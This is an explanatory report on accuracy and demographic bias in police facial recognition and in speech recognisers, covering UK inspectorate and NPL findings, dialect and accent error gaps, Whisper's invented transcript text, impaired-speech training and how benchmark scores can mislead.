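At the Home Office's request, the policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined how forces use the search and published its findings in 2026. Its report, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, calls the search valuable when officers use it appropriately, but says some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* adds that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action.

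Audits could have caught such cases, but only two forces in England and Wales had audited the required 1% of searches. Ten had audited more, seven had no auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 had sent incomplete returns or none. Nearly two thirds of the 779 database users surveyed by the Home Office could not recall any training on face recognition in the previous year, according to Biometric Update.

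The inspectors could not say for certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The records are so poor that the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that there were none. Big Brother Watch, a civil-liberties group that wants strict limits on the technology, cites earlier wrongful arrests, including that of a man held for nine hours. It does not show that differences in error rates between groups caused them.

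### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia for a new national system. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers and almost the same reference photographs. The right person came first in all 3,513 searches. True matches scored at least 3,981 on Idemia's scale and no stranger scored above 3,051, so any threshold between those values would have produced no errors for any group.

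The groups still differed outside that range. At a threshold that gave an overall FPIR of 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women. The differences by sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant and were much smaller than those in Cognitec's software. At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec's software had a lower overall rate (2.7%) but a slightly higher rate for Black women (9.9%).

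A system can make no errors in a test of this size and still make them in use. If 5% of Black women would be falsely matched in some of their photographs, a random sample of 60 would contain none of them about one time in 20. NPL also found the error-free range from the same test's scores, so a fair check would fix the threshold first and then test new people. The analysis excludes comparisons between the two identical twins among the volunteers, who scored as high against each other as true matches usually do. Both algorithms were tested with the same clear photographs and a database of 180,000, whereas the new system will have to search CCTV stills against millions.

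According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, NPL's results and other evidence will determine the recommended settings, which police forces can later consider changing as a matter of operational policy. Another dispute like the one in 2024 is therefore possible. The Home Office planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. When the inspectorate reported, Big Brother Watch said that police were still using the old algorithm. The inspectors made 16 recommendations, including that the Home Office establish the national system by December 2027. On 4 November 2026 the government published the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its response to a consultation on a new law.

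### Live recognition in the street

Some forces also use live recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. An officer may stop a passer-by who is falsely matched. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on video of the same volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff in 2022. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the software recognised 89% of those on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 18,000 people, NPL estimated about one false alert per 5,700 passes by people who were not on it.

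Police guidance suggests keeping false alerts below 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, the estimated rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, so NPL judged the system inequitable for a watchlist of that size. At 55, NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups and judged the system equitable. But there were only seven false alerts at that threshold, from three people, and the group averages imply that one Black woman triggered five of them. A test with so few errors could easily miss a large difference. At a threshold of 40, where errors were more common, the full watchlist of 180,000 produced false alerts on 10.2% of passes by Black women and 0.2% of passes by White women.

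Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Essex Police's impact assessment for Corsight's software proposed a similarity threshold of "0.6 or above" to equalise false positives, a figure taken from NPL's test of a different company's algorithm. Similarity scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so that test could not justify a setting for Corsight. The force later paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

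Researchers at the University of Cambridge had tested the Essex system with paid actors in the first half of 2025, before the pause. At a threshold of 55, false alerts were extremely rare, but the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, compared with 89% in NPL's test. The two tests used different cameras and streets, and possibly different software versions, so the gap has no single known cause. NPL's volunteers were told to walk through the cameras' field of view without looking down at their phones, and every recording day was bright and sunny. Even so, recognition ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus, varying slightly more than it did between demographic groups.

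## Speech recognition for unfamiliar dialects, accents and voices

The police tests showed which people a face search falsely matches, but not why. Researchers can get closer to a cause of errors in speech recognition, because two people can say the same words and a recogniser's model of sounds can be partly separated from its model of word sequences.

### From sound to words

A recogniser first converts a recording into a picture of how strong each band of frequencies is from moment to moment. A traditional system then looks for the word sequence W that maximises

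p(sound | W) × p(W).

The acoustic model, fitted to transcribed recordings, estimates the first factor, which is how probable the sound would be if someone had said W. The language model, fitted to text, estimates the second, which is how probable W is before the sound is considered.

An acoustic model can make errors when a speaker's throat and mouth differ in size from those of the speakers it was trained on. The throat and mouth act roughly like a tube closed at one end, whose lowest resonance is the speed of sound divided by four times its length. This is about 500 Hz for an adult's 17-centimetre tube and about 715 Hz for a child's 12-centimetre tube. A model trained on adults may therefore mistake a child's vowel for a different one. Dialects also change the sounds of words. Some speakers of African American English drop the "t" of "at" or begin "that" with a "d".

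The language model can cause errors even when the acoustic model matches the sound to the right words. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the example "I be in my office by 7:30". In African American English, this "habitual be" means that the speaker is usually there by then. If the sound fits "I be" three times as well as "I'll be", but the language model rates "I'll be" as 20 times more probable, the product of the two scores favours the wrong words by a factor of nearly 7.

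Many recent recognisers use one neural network for both jobs. An encoder turns the sound into features, and a decoder produces the transcript piece by piece from those features and the words already transcribed. The decoder also learns which words tend to follow others, so both kinds of error remain possible.

Most of the shift between speakers is covariate shift, but some is concept shift. *EasyCall corpus* (2021), which introduces recordings of people with impaired speech, describes a speaker who can't pronounce "st" and says something like "top" for "stop". A recogniser that writes "top" has identified the sounds correctly, but the correct transcription for this speaker is "stop". This is concept shift unless the recogniser's input includes information about who is speaking.

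### Five commercial systems in 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that human experts had transcribed. The 73 Black speakers lived in Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina; Washington, DC; or Rochester, New York. The 42 white speakers lived in Sacramento or Humboldt County, California.

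The team cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. To make the two groups comparable, it fitted a model that predicted a speaker's race from age, gender and snippet length. It then paired each snippet from one group with one from the other that had almost the same predicted probability. This left 2,141 snippets per group, with 19.8 hours of audio across both groups.

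The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%. The gap was larger for men (41% against 21%) than for women (30% against 17%). The WER was above 50%, at which point a transcript is of little use, for 23% of snippets from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

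Error rates also varied between sites. A linguist listened to 50 snippets from each of the three sites with Black speakers and counted features of African American English in pronunciation and grammar. "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name" has five features in 13 words, a density of 0.38 per word.

| Site | Speakers | Median WER | Average dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
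| Princeville | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | 18% | – |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | 15% | – |

### Sounds, vocabulary or grammar

A recogniser can't transcribe a word outside its vocabulary, so Koenecke and colleagues first checked whether Black speakers had used more such words. They estimated each system's vocabulary by listing every word it had produced in any transcript. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words Black speakers said and 98.6% of those white speakers said, and the other systems' lists covered similar shares. Missing words therefore can't explain the 16-point gap in error rates.

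For grammar, the team used perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word, given the words before it).

A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely words. The companies' language models were secret, so the team used three public ones. The Black speakers' words were easier to predict for all three. GPT-2, for example, had a perplexity of 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers. One reason is that the Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280). Individual constructions could still be hard to predict, such as "he a pastor", which had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor".

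The most direct test used 206 pairs of identical phrases, five to eight words long, spoken by a Black person and a white person of the same gender and similar age:

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 2.3 |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 1.5 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 2.3 |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 1.9 |

Since the words were the same, vocabulary and grammar cannot explain these differences. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were mainly at fault, probably because the developers had trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers.

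The paper describes the gap on identical phrases as equally large, which is true of the ratio of error rates. In percentage points, however, the gap was about 10 instead of 16, so word choice may have contributed to the gap in the full sample. The shared phrases were also ones like "and then a lot of the", which contain no dialect grammar, so a test on them cannot detect errors that dialect grammar causes elsewhere.

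Martin and Tang tested whether speech recognisers make more errors on habitual "be", which African American English uses for repeated or usual actions. They collected 3,350 uses of "be" by Black speakers, of which 376 were habitual. Google's recogniser got 72% of the other uses right but only 33% of the habitual ones. For DeepSpeech, an open-source system, the figures were 39% and 8%. Google's recogniser also made more errors on the words before a habitual "be", with a word error rate of 55%, compared with 37% before other uses. Habitual "be" remained harder to recognise after Martin and Tang accounted for background noise and speed of speech. It occurs fewer than four times per hour of recording, so by itself it explains little of the overall gap in accuracy between Black and white speakers, though other features of the grammar may cause similar errors.

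### Were the speakers and recordings comparable?

Although the samples were matched on age, gender and length, all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East, so some of the gap could be regional. Koenecke and colleagues replied that WER rose with dialect density and that two very different parts of California had similar error rates. Comparing groups within one region is a better test. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) summarises an earlier study of four groups in the Pacific Northwest. Error rates were lowest for white speakers, followed by speakers of African American English, Yakama English (a Native American variety) and Chicano English. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) also draws its speakers from this region.

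The recording equipment is a more serious problem. Interviewers used cassette tape in Princeville and digital recorders everywhere else, and even identical phrases sound different on tape. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) tested OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on a later release of the same collection of interviews with Black speakers. On single utterances, its WER was 56% for Princeville and 25% to 27% for two sites in Georgia. Its WER was only 29% on 316 utterances by Black residents of Princeville taken from a documentary film, which was recorded with professional equipment.

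The film is an imperfect control because its makers may have chosen people who speak clearly, and people may speak more carefully on camera. Li and colleagues also found that language models trained on transcripts from the other sites predicted the Princeville transcripts less accurately, so the town's speech is unusual as well as badly recorded. The 56% for Princeville combines both effects, as does the relationship between dialect density and WER in the 2020 study, because the site with the densest dialect was also the one with the tapes.

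Tape recording cannot explain the Washington result, however, because the interviews there were digital and the median WER was still 31%. The city supplied more than half of the Black speakers. The 35% average for Black speakers probably overstates the effect of dialect, but a substantial gap would remain without Princeville.

Dependence between snippets from the same speaker is a less serious objection. Koenecke and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.4 percentage points, but each Black speaker contributed 29 snippets on average, and these are far from independent. *Model based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* proposes a regression that accounts for this by giving each speaker a separate random effect. If speakers' average word error rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the gap between the 73 Black and 42 white speakers would be √(15²/73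 + 15²/42), or about 2.9 points. The 16-point gap would still be more than five times that.

### Dialects and accents in recent audits

Developers have reduced the gap for African American English by training on more of it. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using a program that recognises the dialect to select training recordings. Further training (fine-tuning) on these recordings cut the WER for African American English by 7.7% and its disparity with mainstream American English by 38.9%. Both figures are relative, so if the two WERs had been 20% and 16%, the first would have fallen to about 18.5% and the gap from 4 points to about 2.5.

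Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found that speech recognition made more errors for Black tutors than for white tutors. Fine-tuning on Black speech reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. The errors also affected a second program that rated the quality of tutors' talk from the transcripts. It scored Black tutors higher than white tutors when it used human transcripts, but not when it used automatic ones.

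National accents have produced even larger differences. Piratla (2022), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, cites a 2021 study in which leading recognisers had a WER of 4% for American English and 11% to 55% for Indian English. To see whether such gaps have since closed, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. The systems included several versions of Whisper and audio language models, which are text-generating models extended to accept sound. For each set, the team subtracted the WER for a standard accent, American or southern British, from the WER for the accent with the highest average error.

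Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish against southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented against American English in readings from *The Little Prince*. It narrowed significantly over time in two of the eight sets:

- For Vietnamese-accented English in a set of scripted readings, the correlation between release order and gap was −0.60, where −1 would mean that the gap shrank with every release. The best system for this accent, an audio language model from Alibaba's Qwen family, still had a gap of 10 points.
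- For Irish English the correlation was −0.75, but the gap then widened with each of the most recent releases. Meta's Omnilingual, from November 2025, had a gap of 9.2 points, equal to the average for the whole period.

The six other sets show no significant trend. But with only 16 systems, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.5 to be significant, so the test could miss a moderate improvement. The systems were also built for different purposes. Meta designed MMS and Omnilingual to cover over a thousand languages each, so their results are weak evidence of what a developer could achieve in English alone. Customers who can choose among recognisers care about the best one available, which may not be the latest.

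The choice of model affects some speakers far more than others. In one set of short sentences, moving from one version of Whisper to the newer MMS raised the WER by 65 points for speakers with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, but by much less for speakers of American English. Metzger and colleagues blame how developers evaluate their systems. Only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in the systems' technical reports took any account of accent diversity, so a developer could make a system much worse for a minority accent without noticing.

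Metzger and colleagues cite older evidence on age, a 2007 review and a 2008 study of ageing voices, which found that recognisers did worse on children and elderly people. Their own audit compares accents, not ages, so it can't show whether newer systems have narrowed those gaps. Children's voices have very different resonances from adults', so a system's average score on adult speech is no substitute for testing it on children.

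### Invented text after a pause

Recognisers often fail badly on impaired speech. In one commercial-style comparison, *EasyCall corpus* reported a word error rate of 6.55% for healthy speakers and 61.90% for speakers with dysarthria, in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech unclear. Those errors were mostly recognisable, but Whisper introduced a less obvious kind called hallucinations, which are fluent sentences in the transcript that nobody said.

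In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied text that Whisper invented when transcribing interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They ran 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, through Whisper in April and May 2023. Because invented text usually changed from one run to the next, they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed 187 cases. The true number was probably higher, because this method misses invented text that is the same in both transcripts.

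Whisper added invented text to 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. It added "Thank you for watching!" after one speaker's unfinished sentence about Cinderella and the prince. About 38% of the affected transcripts contained more damaging additions: violence or innuendo, made-up facts about people, or false signs of authority such as website addresses. An invented sentence in a medical record or a court transcript can do more harm than many misspelt words.

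Koenecke and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to pauses. When no one is speaking, the audio contains little information for the decoder to use, and it may keep producing text that its training made probable. Silence and background noise made up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the control group's.

The regression only partly supports this explanation. At the groups' average values, the extra silence raises the odds of invented text by about 28%, while having fewer words per segment (12 instead of 16) lowers them by about 20%. Aphasia is associated with a further increase of about 44%, although this estimate is not statistically significant. Within each group, segments with invented text contained barely more silence than the others, so something about the speech or the recordings other than pauses may also contribute.

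In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it produced invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced none on the same segments. The comparison is slightly biased against Whisper because the team had selected the segments on which Whisper had failed. Other recognisers might fail on other segments.

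The openly available versions of Whisper still have this problem. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.88% for the same model on their own test sounds, so the rate depends heavily on the test. They found patterns in the encoder's features that distinguish recordings for which the model is likely to invent text. Adjusting those features during transcription cut the rate to 27.33% but slightly raised the word error rate on real speech.

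*CrisperWhisper* (2024) presents another repair, a modified Whisper that estimates when each word begins and ends. On the recordings from the aphasia study, the model invented no harmful text, but it got stuck repeating words in ten of them. Deleting every word shorter than 50 milliseconds, which is faster than anyone can say a word, removed the repetitions.

### Training on impaired speech

For years, researchers had too few recordings of impaired speech to train on. Between 2008 and 2023, the largest suitable public collection in English held 22 hours from 16 speakers. Over that period, the lowest error rates for dysarthric speech fell to a third of their earlier level, while those for other speech fell to a fifth. The ratio of dysarthric to other error rates therefore grew by two thirds.

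The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, has since collected far more speech. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which progressively destroys the nerves that control the muscles. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data, and the final ranking excluded test sentences whose text also appeared in the training data.

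Whisper large-v2 without additional training had a word error rate of 17.82%. The best of 22 teams reached 8.11%, a reduction of more than half, but it had fine-tuned a different recogniser, NVIDIA's Parakeet, so part of its advantage may have come from the starting model. The third-placed team provides a cleaner comparison because it fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 itself. It reached 10.51%, a reduction of 41%, though not through training alone, because the team also filtered out invented text.

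These averages mostly describe people with Parkinson's disease, who supplied about three quarters of the speech. The five best systems had an average WER of 10.06% for them, compared with 7.36% for people with ALS. The test included too few people with the other three conditions for separate figures. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) reports that speech therapists had rated the intelligibility of most recordings in the collection as minimally impaired. The systems therefore can't be expected to reach a WER of 8% for people whose speech strangers can hardly understand.

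Results also varied widely between individuals. With the winning system, speakers with Parkinson's disease had an average WER of 9.61%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Because WER can't be negative, a spread that large means some speakers had rates far above the average.

The challenge also scored how well each transcript preserved the speaker's meaning. When one speaker asked, "How do you spell exercise?", one system wrote "how do you feel exercise", with a WER of 20% and a meaning score of 42%. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", with a WER of 40% and a meaning score of 90%. Such reversals were uncommon, and Zheng and colleagues found that the two measures ranked the systems in nearly the same order.

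### One speaker on different days

A person's voice changes with a cold, with mood and with age, and the microphone may change too. These changes make speaker identification harder, in which a program names the person speaking instead of transcribing the words. If developers collect everyone's training recordings in a single session, the program can learn features of that day as well as of the voice.

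Yamada, Sugiyama and Matsui treated this as covariate shift in *Semi-supervised speaker identification under covariate shift* (2010). Their method weights the labelled recordings from the first session to match unlabelled ones from the later session, as Ueki and colleagues did with photographs, and also uses the weights in cross-validation. In their experiments, the weighting helped with changes in voice quality, whether speakers repeated the training sentences or said new ones.

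Weighting the training examples can't help if a man with a cold sounds like his brother on a normal day, because the same features then belong to different speakers in different sessions. Someone has to record the man with his cold and label the recording.

### Adapting a recogniser to one person

Speaker adaptation uses a few minutes of a person's speech to adjust a recogniser to that person. In one approach, a program condenses the recordings into a speaker vector, a list of numbers that describes the voice, and the recogniser receives it along with the sound. The vector can help the recogniser choose the right word when one person's "stop" sounds like another's "top".

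The other approach is to fine-tune the recogniser on the person's transcribed recordings. Five minutes of speech contain perhaps 700 words, whereas Whisper large-v2 has 1.55 billion adjustable numbers, so unrestricted training could fit those few sentences perfectly and learn little of general use. Developers can limit the damage by minimising

average loss on the person's speech + λ × (distance from the original settings)²,

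where a larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point. They can also stop early, or adjust only a small part of the network.

Shor, Emanuel and colleagues at Google measured the gains in *Personalizing ASR for Dysarthric and Accented Speech with Limited Data*, published in 2019. Fine-tuning a model for each person cut word error rate (WER) by 62% for speakers with ALS and by 35% for speakers with a foreign accent. About 71% of the improvement came from the first five minutes of speech. For a speaker with ALS, a WER of 30% might therefore fall to about 17% after five minutes and 11% with all the recordings. The speakers with ALS were tested on phrases that people store for later use with a speech device, and free conversation would probably be harder.

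Adapting a system to one speaker has to be weighed against training it better for all speakers. In the 2025 challenge, a team that added speaker vectors to a fine-tuned Whisper ranked fourth on meaning but outside the top five on word error rate (WER), behind teams that used other methods. The teams' systems differed in many ways, so the result does not show how much the vectors contributed.

Personalising a recogniser requires someone to read or transcribe sentences, which can be exhausting for a person with impaired speech, and the provider has to store a separate set of adjustments for every user. Fine-tuning can also make a recogniser less accurate in conditions that differ from its new training data. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on the interviews with Black speakers, its average WER fell from 34% to 27% on held-back utterances but rose from 29% to 82% on the Princeville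 film. The team had left the encoder unchanged, so the failure must have come from changes to the decoder.

That experiment adapted Whisper to a group of speakers, but a model for one person could fail in the same way if all of that person's recordings came from one room and one afternoon. Testing on held-back sentences from the same afternoon would not reveal the problem. For someone with ALS, even a model that works well at first will need new recordings as the person's speech deteriorates.

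## Speech recognisers with similar benchmark scores and different field errors

Researchers have long compared English speech recognisers by their word error rate (WER) on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Recognisers with the same score can have WERs that differ by a factor of two or more on other speech, and recent tests suggest that some newer benchmarks can be similarly misleading.

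### What LibriSpeech contains

LibriSpeech contains about 1,000 hours of recordings of volunteers reading public-domain books aloud for the website LibriVox. Its two test sets, "clean" and "other", are each a little over five hours long, and "other" contains the harder recordings. The readers work alone from a printed text, usually close to the microphone.

In conversation, people say "um", restart sentences and swallow sounds. When they talk over each other, a single microphone records both voices together. Rooms add echo and noise, and traditional telephone lines carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz, which removes much of the difference between "s" and "f". A low WER on LibriSpeech is not evidence that a recogniser can handle any of these conditions.

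### Whisper against a model trained on LibriSpeech

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, the OpenAI recogniser that later studies tested on dialects and impaired speech. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of web audio that came with transcripts and covered many kinds of speakers, rooms and equipment. Roughly 440,000 of those hours were English speech with English transcripts.

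For comparison they picked a version of wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, because its score on the clean test set was closest to Whisper's. The WERs of the two models include:

| Test set | Kind of speech | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech other | Harder audiobook recordings | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| WSJ | Newspaper text read aloud | 7.7% | 3.9% |
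| Common Voice | Sentences read by volunteers | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | 17.9% | 7.3% |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| AMI, headsets | Meetings | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| AMI, one distant microphone | Meetings | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| CHiME-6 | Dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Average of 13 sets, without LibriSpeech clean | | 29.3% | 12.8% |

Whisper's advantage is smallest on the other LibriSpeech set, where it makes 16% fewer errors. Its three largest relative reductions in errors, of 70% to 75%, are on Common Voice, the related Artie set and sentences from Wikipedia, all of which are read speech rather than conversation. The LibriSpeech model therefore has trouble with unfamiliar voices and microphones even when people read from a text.

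Whisper also becomes less accurate when recording conditions change. Its word error rate more than doubles from the headset to the distant microphone in the AMI meeting recordings, and it gets about one word in four wrong on CHiME-6's dinner-party recordings.

### Human scores and zero-shot tests

The 2015 paper "Deep Speech 2" reported a word error rate of 5.3% on LibriSpeech clean, slightly below the 5.8% it measured for people, and suggested that a general-purpose system probably had little room left to improve on clean read speech. Within seven years the best result was 1.4%. But when Radford and colleagues compared models trained on LibriSpeech with a human transcriber, those that matched or beat the person on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as the person on other recordings.

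Radford and colleagues argue that the model's and the person's scores on LibriSpeech measure different abilities. The model has trained on hundreds of hours of audiobooks with transcripts in the same format, so its score measures performance on a familiar distribution. The person is tested on a new distribution, having had little or no practice on that material.

A zero-shot test removes this advantage by evaluating a model on a dataset without first training it on that dataset's training portion. All of Whisper's scores in the table are zero-shot, and its accuracy across datasets was close to that of the human transcriber. On 25 other recordings, four professional human services did better than Whisper by less than one percentage point, and a service that combined people with software did better by 1.15 points.

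A "zero-shot" test of a speech recogniser trained on web data may still include recordings from the training data. To reduce this risk, Radford and colleagues removed training transcripts that matched the test sets they considered most at risk of overlap, such as one built from TED talks.

Scoring also affected the comparison. Koluguri, Meister and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preference-ASR* that popular test sets follow inconsistent conventions for numbers, hesitations, names and capitals. This is a form of concept shift, since the same speech can have different correct transcripts in different test sets. Radford and colleagues dealt with it by converting all transcripts to a standard form before counting errors. They had developed the conversion rules while inspecting Whisper's output, so they checked them against rules written independently for the 2020 study of Black and white speakers.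 The results differed little on most datasets, but their own rules favoured Whisper on WSJ, Switchboard and CallHome (another telephone set). Part of Whisper's advantage on those three datasets may therefore come from formatting.

### Effective robustness

A model can do better than another on shifted data simply because it is better at everything. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020 to measure

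effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the original test.

The prediction comes from a curve fitted to ordinary models, usually ones trained on the original benchmark's data. Because a lower word error rate (WER) is better, effective robustness is the predicted WER minus the measured one, the reverse of the subtraction used for accuracy.

Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 both have a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech clean, so any curve predicts the same WER for both on the other sets. Whatever that prediction is, it cancels when we subtract one model's effective robustness from the other's:

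(predicted − 12.8) − (predicted − 29.3) = 16.5 percentage points.

If wav2vec 2.0 lies exactly on the curve, its own effective robustness is zero and Whisper's is 16.5 points.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be inaccurate. A recogniser with a WER of 30% on LibriSpeech and 32% elsewhere would be very robust by this measure but of little use. The smallest version of Whisper is a milder example. Its WER on LibriSpeech clean is 6.7%, two and a half times that of wav2vec 2.0, but on other datasets it roughly matches the best model trained on LibriSpeech.

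Effective robustness also depends on which test counts as the original. LibriSpeech matches the training data of wav2vec 2.0 but is a shifted test for Whisper. Suppose fine-tuning Whisper on audiobooks lowered its WER on LibriSpeech to 1.5% and left its other scores unchanged. Its effective robustness would fall, because the curve would now predict lower errors on the other tests, even though the model would be no worse on any recording. The average WERs of 12.8% and 29.3% don't have this problem.

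### When accuracy lies on a line

Effective robustness is useful only if ordinary models' scores on the original test predict their scores on the shifted one. Miller, Taori and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that they often do. They plotted image classifiers' accuracy on an original test against their accuracy on a shifted one, stretching both axes near 0% and 100%. Models with different architectures and amounts of training data fell close to one straight line. Recht and colleagues had found the same pattern with their second ImageNet test set, on which every model scored lower but the ranking stayed almost the same.

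When models fall on such a line, a developer can choose between them by their original scores, even though those scores overstate how well the models will perform in deployment. But the line is based only on the models that researchers happened to plot, most of which were trained on similar data. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 were trained on different data from each other, and their LibriSpeech scores don't predict which would do better in a meeting.

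Miller and colleagues found only weak correlations between accuracy on the original and shifted tests for some artificially corrupted images and for microscope images of tissue from different hospitals. Radford and colleagues cite an image model that gained 9.2% in accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, with no average gain on seven other datasets. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models with higher accuracy on the original test had lower accuracy on the shifted one. They suggested that earlier studies had missed such cases because they looked at too narrow a selection of models.

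*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal et al., 2024) showed that the correlation can turn negative when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain irrelevant features that a model can use to fit those labels. VoxPopuli, the collection of parliamentary speeches, has many wrong transcripts and has become a test case for current recognisers.

### Current leaderboards

Developers now commonly report an average over several datasets. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, describe a public ranking that compared 86 systems by March 2026. The main English ranking uses clips of up to about 30 seconds from audiobooks, meetings, earnings calls, talks, podcasts and the European Parliament, and a separate one uses longer recordings. Their average WERs include:

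| System | Short clips | Long recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% |
| NVIDIA Canary-Qwen | 5.63% | 11.2% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% |

Canary-Qwen is nearly two points better than Whisper on short clips but no better on long recordings. Cohere's system beats ElevenLabs's on short clips but makes about a third more errors on long ones. The long recordings also come from a different mix of sources, including interviews with Black speakers, so length is not the only difference between the two sets. Srivastav and colleagues suggest that commercial systems may do well on long recordings because they are fine-tuned for particular kinds of audio, but the companies don't disclose enough to check.

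Noise can also change how models rank. Radford and colleagues added white noise or pub noise to LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 models whose training had included that dataset. Many of those models beat Whisper when the speech was 10,000 times as powerful as the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels), but all of them did worse than Whisper when the speech was less than ten times as powerful as pub noise (below 10 decibels).

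Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard* extends such tests to echo, distance and moving speakers, using a hidden test set. According to the summary in *FFASR Leaderboard*, speech recorded across a noisy room consistently has several times the word error rate of the same speech recorded close to the microphone. Since the words and speakers are the same, the difference must come from the acoustics.

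### Tests on private and newly recorded speech

A public test set becomes less useful once developers can train on it or choose between models by their scores on it. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such training. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced 11 private test sets, with about 30 hours of scripted and conversational English in five national accents. The organisers publish only averages over several sets, so developers can't tune a model to one of them. But the two companies that supplied the recordings also sell speech data to developers. A model trained on similar recordings from the same supplier could have an advantage, and the organisers leave the private sets out of the default ranking.

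In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) used transcription errors in VoxPopuli to look for direct signs that 11 open recognisers had adapted to that benchmark. A recogniser that repeats a mistake in the official transcript probably didn't get it from the audio. The team flagged 1,113 errors where several other recognisers unanimously disagreed with the transcript. These affect about 3% of the words. Human annotators had also marked 93% of the errors in a sample the team checked.

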